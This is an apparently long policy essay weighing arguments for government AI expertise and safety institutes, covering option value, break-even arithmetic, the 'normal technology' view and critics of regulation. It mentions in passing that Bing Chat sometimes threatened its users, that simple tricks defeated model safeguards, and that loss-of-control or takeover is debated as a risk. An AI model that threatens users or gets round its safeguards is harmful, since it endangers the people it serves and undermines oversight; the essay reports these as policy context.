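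Pindyck then worked out when a government should impose a permanent limit on a pollutant if the harm from each unit of it changes unpredictably over time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the limit once the expected harm it prevents equals its cost. He found that the government should wait until the harm per unit is γ/(γ − 1) times that level. γ (gamma) is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows, so the factor rises. With a discount rate of 4% and harm that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, γ is 2, and the government should wait until the harm per unit is twice as high as the usual test requires.

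This supports Winter and Bullock's caution about heavy laws, within limits. In Pindyck's model, the harm rises or falls gradually, so the government can watch it and act when it reaches the threshold. AI-assisted fraud might grow from year to year in this way, but the model does not fit a disaster that arrives without warning, because there would be no threshold to watch for.

A reader who fears such a disaster can point to AI harms that would be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock give an example themselves. If a foreign government or a criminal group stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could use the model as it pleased, and the developer could not recall it.

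Winter and Bullock also have evidence that mistaken laws last. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to soon revisit a mistaken statute. They apply this to deregulation too. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress would probably not have reversed it or replaced it with a national law.

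Economists who study environmental policy often find that the difficulty of reversing a policy matters more than the permanence of the damage. Charles Sims of the University of Tennessee attributes this to sunk costs and political inflexibility. He later examined cases with a tipping point, beyond which the damage becomes irreversible. Someone who expects a tipping point in AI could reasonably doubt that the usual finding applies.

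Option value favours measures that produce information and are easy to undo, such as a testing institute, whose budget a minister can cut within a year. It does not settle whether a government should pass strict AI laws now.

Winter and Bullock also appeal to people who want strict laws now. They think an international treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, so supporters of a ban should back capacity in the meantime. This political judgement could be wrong even if the economic argument is right.

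### What a head start is worth

Winter and Bullock say capacity must exist before the need for it is obvious. A hypothetical example helps show how much that could be worth.

Suppose a government can spend £300 million on AI staff and tools that would let it respond two years sooner if a serious problem arose. Suppose also that each year of delay would cost the country £10 billion. The earlier response would then save £20 billion if the problem arose, but the spending would save nothing if it never did.

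The spending breaks even when the chance of the problem, multiplied by £20 billion, equals £300 million. That chance is 1.5%.

But a head start helps only if the government uses it. If ministers acted on the warning only half the time, because they doubted it or faced pressure from industry, the expected saving would fall to £10 billion, and the chance needed for the spending to break even would double to 3%.

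Neither figure requires proof that the problem will arise. A minister who put the chance at only 5% should still pay. This is the strongest form of the capacity argument, but the result depends heavily on the £10 billion figure. If a year's delay cost £1 billion, the chance would have to be 15% to justify the spending, or 30% if ministers ignored half the warnings. The example also leaves out false alarms, in which the government spends money or restricts a product because of a danger that does not exist.

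### The claim about wasted money

Winter and Bullock go much further. They argue that governments should put "almost unlimited" money, effort and political capital into optionality. They write that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation.

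If the same £300 million has a 5% chance of success, it breaks even if success is worth £6 billion, or 20 times the cost, which is demanding but imaginable. For a thousandfold return, success would have to be worth £6 trillion, or 20,000 times the cost. The 5% therefore has to be the chance of a very large benefit, not just of "some positive impact".

The two authors would probably answer that the stakes are that high. If a transition like the industrial revolution were worth £600 trillion, a £6 trillion benefit would mean making it go 1% better. A major law might plausibly do that, but it is harder to believe that one testing programme would, since ministers are free to ignore its results.

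The 5% also depends on several conditions. Someone must develop transformative AI, officials must learn something useful that they would otherwise have missed, the government must act on it, and the action must help. If the chance of transformative AI is 40% and each later condition has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the result is 5%. If the chance of transformative AI is instead 4%, the result is 0.5%, and the £300 million breaks even only if success is worth £60 billion. So Winter and Bullock's arithmetic still depends on the assumption they chose not to defend. Their conclusion may hold at a low estimate, but only if the benefit is larger.

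A reader can accept the whole calculation without accepting "almost unlimited". The calculation shows that the programme as a whole would be worth its cost, but a finance ministry has to decide whether to spend the next pound. The first 30 people who can test a model for dangerous abilities may be extremely valuable, and the three-thousandth much less so. Governments also face other unlikely disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and cannot spend without limit on each of them. Winter and Bullock sensibly restrict the claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but this leaves the size of the budget open.

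Winter and Bullock also treat the 95% as merely wasted, whereas critics who fear that capacity leads to regulation would consider part of it harmful. Elsewhere in the essay, Winter and Bullock are warier of small chances of enormous outcomes. Some scholars defend strict precaution by saying that even a tiny risk of an "infinite" loss, such as extinction, outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the potential benefits of AI might be just as large. A sceptic could answer their case for unlimited spending the same way.

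### How long capacity takes to build

The value of starting early depends on how much time it saves. Winter and Bullock say governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers, but the British record suggests that recruitment doesn't take that long.

The British government went from one AI researcher to more than 30 in the eleven months to May 2024, according to the chair of its AI Security Institute. By then the institute had tested publicly available models for skills relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, and for their ability to act on their own. It had found that even basic tricks could defeat the models' safeguards. It had also tested one frontier model before release and published Inspect, free software that others could use to run their own evaluations.

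Britain's team had favourable conditions, with money, the Prime Minister's backing and promises of access from the leading companies. Winter and Bullock report that the American government and the European Union are struggling to fill AI jobs, because companies may pay many times a government salary and government hiring is slow. Britain is one successful case, and another country might take much longer.

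It is also unclear whether a crisis would speed up hiring or slow it down. Ministers would have money and a strong motive, as Britain's did in 2023. But several governments and all the companies might be competing for the same few hundred people in the same month.

The claim that capacity takes years to build is more convincing for legal powers. A government that wants the power to inspect a company's systems has to draft a law, get it through a legislature and perhaps defend it in court. But an institute that tests models with companies' agreement does not supply that power. Its budget pays for the part of capacity that a determined government could build in months, as Britain showed.

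In the invented example, then, two years may be too generous for an institute alone. If each year of delay still costs £10 billion and the institute still costs £300 million, these are the chances at which the spending breaks even:

| Time saved | Ministers always act | Ministers act half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.5% | 3% |
| One year | 3% | 6% |
| Six months | 6% | 12% |

A supporter could answer that a year matters more with AI than with most technologies. Winter and Bullock note that models have been improving exponentially by some measures and now help write the code for their successors. If that continues, £10 billion may be too low a figure for a year's delay, and a shorter head start could be worth as much as a longer one in a slower field.

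### Whether expertise lasts

Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more talented people than they currently need, so that a reserve is ready when something goes wrong. Unlike a flood wall, a team of AI specialists may not still be effective after ten quiet years. People who have little to do tend to leave, particularly when companies would pay them far more, and the team's knowledge of particular models soon becomes outdated. If a fifth of a team of 30 left each year and nobody replaced them, about 15 would remain after three years.

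A government therefore has to keep paying. At the UK institute's current £66 million a year, £300 million lasts about four and a half years, and a full decade costs £660 million. If the institute gave ministers a one-year head start and they used it half the time, the chance of the problem arising during that decade would have to be about 13% to justify that cost, compared with 6% in the table. A 13% chance is still far short of proof, but a sceptic might reasonably put the chance lower.

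Regular testing helps maintain expertise. Winter and Bullock point out that an agency that evaluates models gains practice as well as results, so a test that finds nothing dangerous still has some value. The practice is fairly narrow, though, because staff who test models with a company's cooperation learn little about what to do when a company refuses or when a stolen model is already in use.

The reserve corps would be a cheaper way to keep knowledge current, since its members would work on AI in their ordinary jobs. But many of the people who know the most recent models work for the companies that build them. If one of those models caused an emergency, the government could end up asking the developer's own staff, or a competitor's, how dangerous the model was.

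## Why some who doubt catastrophic AI risk also want government expertise

Winter and Bullock wrote for readers who think AI might soon change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect changes on that scale to take decades, and they doubt that AI will escape human control. They still want governments to hire technical experts, fund research on AI's risks and build early warning systems. Their support suggests that the argument for building government capacity does not depend on expecting a catastrophe.

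### What "normal" means

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published the essay in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. Such technologies can transform a society, but only after people turn inventions into products and reorganise their work around them. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

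Safety concerns slow the process further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's tests, but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm from AI, including job losses, mass surveillance and greater inequality, and they accept that terrorists may use it. They are most doubtful about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that research could help settle the question.

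Some who doubt catastrophic AI risk compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today would reveal whether one will happen in the next decade. If a risk is speculative in the sense that more research could resolve the uncertainty, that is a reason to study it. The comparison overstates what AI research can settle, though, because astronomers had a well-tested theory of how asteroids move and AI researchers have no comparable theory.

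### Why they distrust probabilities

An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of many past accidents. A poker player can calculate the odds of a hand because the rules fix what can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI risk have neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model. These forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

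In the earlier invented example, a £300 million head start broke even if the chance of a serious problem was 1.5%. A forecaster who put the chance at 0.1% would refuse to pay for it, and one who put it at 10% would pay. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the minister has no record or model for choosing between the two forecasts.

These skeptics think estimates of how a policy would change the risk are as unreliable as estimates of the risk itself. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI might contain a dangerous system, but it might also leave thousands of products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would expose them all. An analyst would have to guess whether the policy reduced or increased the danger.

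They also object on moral grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recall that many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 thought the government was overstepping its authority, since its reasons made sense only to people who already shared the bill's premises. This objection is much weaker against the government hiring engineers, which costs taxpayers money but does not restrict what anyone may do.

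A minister who funds a programme without stating a probability of catastrophe may still be assuming one. But the objection to relying on such probabilities is why Narayanan and Kapoor looked for policies that forecasters with very different estimates could all support.

These skeptics want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. Officials would fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI, which might require new laws. They would also tell researchers which kinds of evidence help them decide. One useful kind is evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

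Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such research will end the dispute about AI's future, because the two camps interpret the same evidence differently. But the research can still answer narrower questions. A study of whether AI helps fraudsters, and which defences stop them, could be useful both to people who fear superintelligence and to people who think the idea is incoherent.

### The no-regret test

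Narayanan and Kapoor set two conditions for policy under this kind of disagreement. First, people with a wide range of values should be able to accept the policy, which rules out restrictions on freedom that they could reasonably reject. Second, the policy should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its main assumptions prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies.

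Applied to five measures they discuss, the test gives roughly these results. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.

| Measure | If AI resembles earlier technologies | If AI becomes very hard to control | Restriction on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Officials buy and oversee AI more competently | Officials understand the danger sooner | None |
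| Research on risks | Shows which harms are common and which defences work | Shows which methods of control fail | None |
| Early warning system | Gives defenders time to fix weaknesses | Gives ministers time to respond | None, unless companies must report |
| Licences for powerful models | Leave the market to a few companies | May keep dangerous systems in few hands | Heavy |
| Promoting open-weight models | Spreads power and helps defenders | May release a system that nobody can recall | None |

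Government expertise, research and early warning make sense whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or leads to superintelligence, whereas licences would do harm if AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models but recommend them only cautiously, because they acknowledge that this policy could backfire if they are wrong about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that measures such as technical expertise would help governments reduce AI risks "even if it turns out that we have been wrong" about AI's impact. Their case for government capacity does not assume that AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2023 British ministers justified public funding for an institute on the grounds that grave risks might be real. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gravest risks probably are not real, but they would still fund government expertise.

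The skeptics' argument for government expertise assumes that AI will matter. Officials will need experts to deal with fraud and unreliable products if the skeptics are right about catastrophic risk, and to deal with something worse if they are wrong. Someone who expected AI to fade away would see little need for these experts. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts that AI, unlike cryptocurrency, will not become a niche that most people can ignore.

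The "no regret" test also takes little account of cost. A measure passes if it does some good in every future, however little, so a department of five thousand would pass as easily as a team of five experts. A health minister who lost £66 million a year to an AI institute might well regret the policy even if the institute did some good. Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose a budget.

In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applied a more formal version of the test. It imagined five futures, including one in which a few companies dominate the market and another in which the United States and China race each other. It then identified twenty policy options that performed well in all five, and assessed how urgent and how politically difficult each was. The method gives a government more help in choosing what to do first, but a policy that works in all five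 futures may still fail in one the analysts did not imagine.

### Studying attackers as well as models

The UK institute's founders planned to test models for dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers already focus too much on harmful capabilities and know surprisingly little about how attackers actually use AI. Databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they reflect what journalists choose to cover.

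They want government expertise because whether a use of AI is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. A criminal planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into revealing passwords, might ask a model to summarise social media profiles and then write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests. An official would therefore learn little about fraud from a test showing that the model writes persuasive emails. By studying real attacks, the official could learn which steps AI had made easier and where an email filter could stop such attacks.

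Studying harms after they occur works better for phishing than for biological weapons. Frauds happen constantly, so researchers have plenty to study, but they cannot learn how terrorists use AI to make a pathogen until some have tried. For rare and disastrous harms, testing a model beforehand may provide some of the only evidence available, though such tests have limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments can protect people without knowing exactly what a model can do. A terrorist still has to obtain materials and equipment, and officials can make that harder now. This is a serious challenge to the institutes, because if a government should screen orders for synthetic DNA whatever a model can do, testing the model cannot change that decision. A test might still be valuable if it persuaded ministers to act sooner or spend more.

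People who doubt catastrophic AI risk but want government expertise won't necessarily support an institute that mainly tests frontier models. Their priorities would also require staff who investigate fraud and work with the targets of cyberattacks, and a government could put many of these staff in its existing agencies.

### What the expertise would be for

In May 2026 the same pair wrote about what governments should do after finding a danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling some products.

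Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three features:

- It restricts people because of harms that officials expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification Kapoor and Narayanan require. They rank voluntary testing before release low, and say it could help if it gave defenders time to prepare. Licensing and restrictions on open-weight models rank much higher. Kapoor and Narayanan think these would gain only a few months, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

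They also worry that such powers would grow. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Governments can misjudge a technology, as this case shows, but they would not necessarily misjudge AI in the same way.

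The essay limits what governments should use their capacity for. Officials would run early warning systems and pass information to those who have to defend themselves, such as hospitals and power companies. They would need a much stronger case before deciding which models companies could release. But Kapoor and Narayanan propose no law to hold governments to these limits.

Winter and Bullock want this expertise partly so that a government could regulate strictly if it had to, while Kapoor and Narayanan hope that better defences will make strict controls unnecessary. The difference matters because a testing institute trains people to examine models, and a licensing office needs the same people. A minister who founds an advisory institute cannot promise that a successor will keep it advisory. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about AI, an institute that grew into a licensing office would do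 harm, and would fail their own test.

They add that the United States has neglected these defences partly because its state capacity is weak. Improving them requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can act against a few companies alone. An AI institute would not solve that problem. It might discover a flaw in hospital software within days, but the hospitals would still need someone to fix it.

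### Policies that produce evidence

During the dispute over SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. The seventeen signatories, including Narayanan, also asked policymakers to invest in research on marginal risk and recommended an early warning system combining laboratory tests with reports of real harm. They did not apply the same standard to these efforts to gather evidence.

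They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how governments would respond to possible events. For example, a government might decide now to require stricter checks on DNA orders if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Two people could agree on that rule even if one expected the event next year and the other never expected it. The government would need someone who could tell whether the condition had been met, which would give a testing institute a clear purpose.

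After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill. They found clear evidence that AI already contributes to scams, biased decisions and breaches of privacy. The evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete, and experts' estimates of when harm might occur ranged from months to decades away.

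The California group recommended policies that would generate better evidence, such as rules requiring companies to publish safety information and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. These would place duties on developers, unlike a government institute that tests models by agreement. Someone could support compulsory reporting and see little need for an institute, or the reverse.

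The group also defined evidence broadly, to include simulations and comparisons with other industries. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous harm. On this definition, a test can provide evidence of a danger before it has harmed anyone. But a broad definition also makes agreement easier. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), two American administrations with sharply different views on regulation both told agencies to base policy on evidence.

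In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) listed fifteen goals for policies meant to gather evidence. The list begins with government institutes that research risks and evaluate systems, and most of the rest are duties for developers, such as registering models and reporting incidents. They distinguished "process" regulation, which governs how developers work, from "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. They argued that poor understanding of AI may be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now.

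### How much the agreement proves

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and improves very rapidly. The two groups found points of agreement despite expecting very different futures. The three researchers' median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

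Both sides nevertheless agreed that governments should build the technical expertise to track AI. They thought governments could help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake, and should watch for any company making very rapid progress in secret.

This agreement is good evidence that some government expertise would be useful across very different futures, because each side had reason to be suspicious of policies that made sense only on the other's assumptions. But the statements are less independent than they look. Narayanan signed the 2024 statement, reviewed a draft of the California report and co-wrote the essay with the *AI 2027* researchers. Bommasani also signed in 2024 and was a lead writer of the California report. Most of the people involved also work on AI, a field that would benefit from more public money.

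The 2024 group ended with four milestones, including a taxonomy of AI risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues called them "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", and noted that other researchers had already published a taxonomy. One could make a similar complaint about "technical expertise in government", which could mean a procurement adviser or a laboratory for testing pathogens.

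Their survey of seven jurisdictions in February 2025 also suggests which forms of agreement are easiest to act on. Britain and Canada had each created an institute but met none of the other fourteen goals. The United States had an institute and had partly proposed two other measures without enacting them. The European Union had adopted all but one of the fifteen goals at least in part. The institute was the most widely adopted measure, and a government could create one without requiring anything of a company.

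Measures that bind companies have been harder to pass, at least in Washington. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though both camps supported all three.

The agreement is also weakest on how to respond to a worrying result. Suppose an institute found that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan's approach would have officials warn the companies that sell synthetic DNA and tighten checks on orders, while Thompson's would allow the government to stop the model's release. People on both sides could have supported hiring the staff who ran the test, but they would want the government to use the results differently.

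## Objections from those who want evidence first and those who want action first

Some critics of the agreement on government expertise think officials should leave AI alone until someone shows that it does specific harm, and they suspect that an office set up to find dangers will end up controlling the technology. Others think governments already know enough to pass laws, and suspect that ministers fund research to delay doing so.

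### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has spent more than thirty years defending "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to create new things without asking for approval. In an R Street interview, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasted it with the "mother, may I" approach of the precautionary principle. According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrow laws should deal with particular abuses.

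Thierer (2024) applied this to AI in testimony to a House subcommittee. He pointed out that the federal government already had 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments, many of which were dealing with algorithms in their own fields. He asked Congress to give them a chance before adding another bureaucracy. He wrote that the United States has no "Federal Computer Commission" and relies on laws and agencies much older than the internet.

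He was criticizing President Biden's executive order on AI, and his statement does not mention the new safety institute. He praised NIST, the institute's parent agency, for its voluntary guidance on AI risk, but objected to a new "regulatory superstructure" and to treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar argument in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote. He wanted governments to rely on existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risks, and complained that the discussion still consisted mostly of "research questions and hypotheticals".

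These positions leave more room for an AI safety institute than one might expect. Thierer's test depends on whether a threat is concrete and near, and Casado's on how much danger AI adds. Somebody has to investigate both questions. A critic who wants evidence first can object to who does that work or how officials will use the results, but can hardly object to the work itself. Some supporters of light regulation accept this. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, for example, welcomed CAISI as an "early alert system".

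Winter and Bullock reply to Thierer that a hands-off policy usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting how far AI will advance. They describe the disagreement fairly but do not settle it, because their own case starts from an assumption about AI's future that they chose not to defend.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Information about almost any technology has some value to a government, and the capacity argument for AI also applies to drones. Officials will buy drones, police them and fund research on them. Manufacturers know more about their products than officials do, and they compete with one another. Some tests need military secrets, and assembling a team of specialists takes time. The same is true of gene editing and quantum computers. If the argument justifies an institute for each of these technologies, it gives a finance minister no reason to put AI first.

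Thierer's remark about computers makes the objection harder to dismiss. An official in 1960 could have made the same argument about computers, yet the United States never set up a computer commission, and by Thierer's count 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are now American. But the government did pay to measure digital technology. NIST, which houses the small AI institute, was testing facial recognition systems years before the institute existed. Thierer's example is therefore a stronger argument against creating a powerful new agency than against funding a team of testers in an existing one.

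Defenders of the institutes usually reply that AI is different because it moves so fast and because companies keep so much secret.

Winter and Bullock argue that institutions are bad at grasping exponential growth. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. These examples weaken the capacity argument, because the agency had plenty of energy experts and still got it wrong. Expertise alone doesn't protect a government from surprise, though an institute that tests each model as it appears has less need to forecast.

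The point about secrecy is stronger. Casper and colleagues write that before 2020 the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available, and that developers have since become more selective. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Officials following AI through public papers, as Whittlestone and Clark propose, would have learned little about that failure.

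AI companies have secrets, but so do drug companies, and governments require them to hand over trial results before they can sell a medicine. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to compel disclosure than to fund an institute that has to ask for it.

Speed and secrecy narrow the list of technologies that deserve an institute, but not by enough. Video game companies also work quickly and in secret, and no government would pay to avoid being surprised by the next game. A surprise from AI could do far more harm, so the reply succeeds only if its supporters add that grave harm is more likely or more severe with AI than with most things a government could study.

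Critics of that claim include Broughel, who in *Rules for Robots* urges policymakers to remember trade-offs and avoid "Pascal's mugging". In the philosophers' puzzle behind that phrase, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet seems worthwhile even if the stranger is almost certainly lying. An institute's supporters make the same mistake if they rely on the size of a catastrophe and never say how likely they think it is. They can avoid it by stating a probability that is not tiny and saying what evidence would lower it.

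### How much the monitors can know

Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that officials could learn enough to oversee AI well. In any regulated industry, she wrote, companies know far more about what is going on than their regulators do. AI makes this worse, because developers are still finding out what their own systems can do.

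Howell drew on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. She counted 767 uses of "risk" in the European Union's AI Act and 101 in Biden's executive order. The order never mentions uncertainty, and the Act mentions it only in the legal sense. In her view, both documents assumed that companies already knew which dangers their products posed. Companies would have to name responsible people and write elaborate plans, while the real uncertainty remained.

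This objection is stronger against those rules than against an AI safety institute. The UK institute's founders began by admitting that nobody knew what the next models would do, and an experiment can turn some of Knight's uncertainty into risk. An uplift study, for example, gives officials an estimate of how much a model helps a novice, where before they could only guess. But an institute cannot write a test for a danger that nobody has imagined, so it cannot prevent every surprise, and Howell's argument still applies to the rest.

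Howell did not oppose monitoring, but she wanted the monitors to understand the industries that use AI and to have practice making decisions under uncertainty. A government that took her advice would hire people who had run hospitals or banks as well as people who had trained models.

### Whether an institute grows into a regulator

Winter and Bullock themselves raise the best-known objection, that officials with hammers might "hallucinate nails". This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply to an institute that looks for dangers. Alarming results help the institute ask for a larger budget, whereas years of reassuring ones may lead a minister to ask why it still exists. And if the government does decide to regulate, the institute's staff are the obvious people to draft the rules.

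Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, called the American institute an "unaccountable new regulator" in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024). "Regulator" was wrong, because the institute had no power to regulate anyone. "Unaccountable" was more accurate, since Congress had not created the institute. Winfree also objected to its staff, particularly Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%. A researcher's personal forecast could matter a good deal if the institute's test results were ambiguous and secret, but it would matter little if the tests were sound and public.

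Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that testing, hiring and reporting are not powers that officials can easily abuse. They admit they cannot rule out abuse.

The American record gives this reply mixed support. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law only in June 2026, more than two and a half years after the Commerce Department announced the institute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The White House has exercised much tighter control than Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director in April after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Such control keeps the centre answerable to the government, but it would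 also let an administration bury a result it disliked, which is not what Winter and Bullock meant by oversight.

When the government did restrict a model, it acted through export controls rather than through the institute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these controls, which normally govern sales abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested a model days beforehand, but that its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

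R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer and Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, called the move an "escalation of government intervention". James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute complained that informal security reviews can hold up a model with little public explanation (reproduced in the blog Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*).

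The episode counts against both sides. Officials intervened without waiting for a testing centre to become a regulator, so denying CAISI funding would not have prevented the intervention. But Winter and Bullock expect better-informed governments to respond less heavy-handedly, and this government used export controls even though it had a testing centre.

There are also signs of the growth that critics predicted. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. On 10 November a Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, and a Republican, Mike Lawler, introduced a bill to make reviews before release compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to adopt the reviewers' recommendations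 first. The bill came five months after the order and has not become law. It would also give the reviews to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, so testing could grow into regulation even if CAISI stayed small.

Casper and colleagues do not think such growth would be sinister. They argue that if information about AI leads to stricter rules, it will be because it persuaded lawmakers, and that a democratic society does not need protection from information. They are right if the information is accurate and complete, but less persuasive if an institute chooses which dangers to look for and lawmakers hear only about the ones it finds. Publishing reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones would address much of this concern at little cost.

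Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* proposes a different safeguard: Congress would write the American institute into law and dedicate it to "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety. That would make it harder for the institute to expand its own mission. It might also make the institute less useful, because an agency limited to studying dangers Congress already finds realistic would struggle to notice others.

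### What the money and the people would otherwise do

Winfree also objected to where the American institute's money came from. He wrote that the Biden administration had taken $10 million from a fund for modernising government technology, and that the institute also appeared to be benefiting from $337 million meant to bring fast internet to rural homes. Transformer describes a $10 million payment from the modernisation fund as a loan that the centre would have to repay. The $337 million is about 34 times the centre's usual annual budget, so the centre can hardly have received most of it.

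The more serious, general objection is that a government that spends a pound on a disputed danger cannot spend it on a measure it knows will work. Supporters sometimes answer that closing an institute would not send its budget to malaria clinics. That may be true, but a minister could defend almost any spending that way. A better answer would need figures showing that the institute's information is worth more than the proven programme.

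Other critics fear lost innovation. McBride, in *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, argues that the AI safety lobby's ideas are stifling American companies and helping the country's adversaries catch up. In February 2025, when layoffs threatened the American institute, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that closing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Givens is probably right about a voluntary institute, because companies could decline to take part, as Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had done.

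Staff may be a tighter constraint than money. McBride (2024) wrote in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* that NIST already lacked the resources for its responsibilities, and that the dispute over the institute might put it under more pressure. He cited press reports that some staff feared Christiano's appointment would damage the institute's objectivity. Emily Bender, a University of Washington professor, complained that the government had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios".

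Howell points out that developers and regulators compete for the same small pool of people. More funding cannot quickly increase the number of people able to test AI well, and someone testing a chatbot for knowledge of pathogens is not available to test benefits software for errors. Supporters can reply that some of these people joined the government only to work on grave risks. If so, closing the institute would send them back to companies and leave the benefits software untested.

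### Evidence as a reason for delay

Casper and colleagues, who want governments to act sooner, compare the debate about AI with earlier debates about tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues put these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

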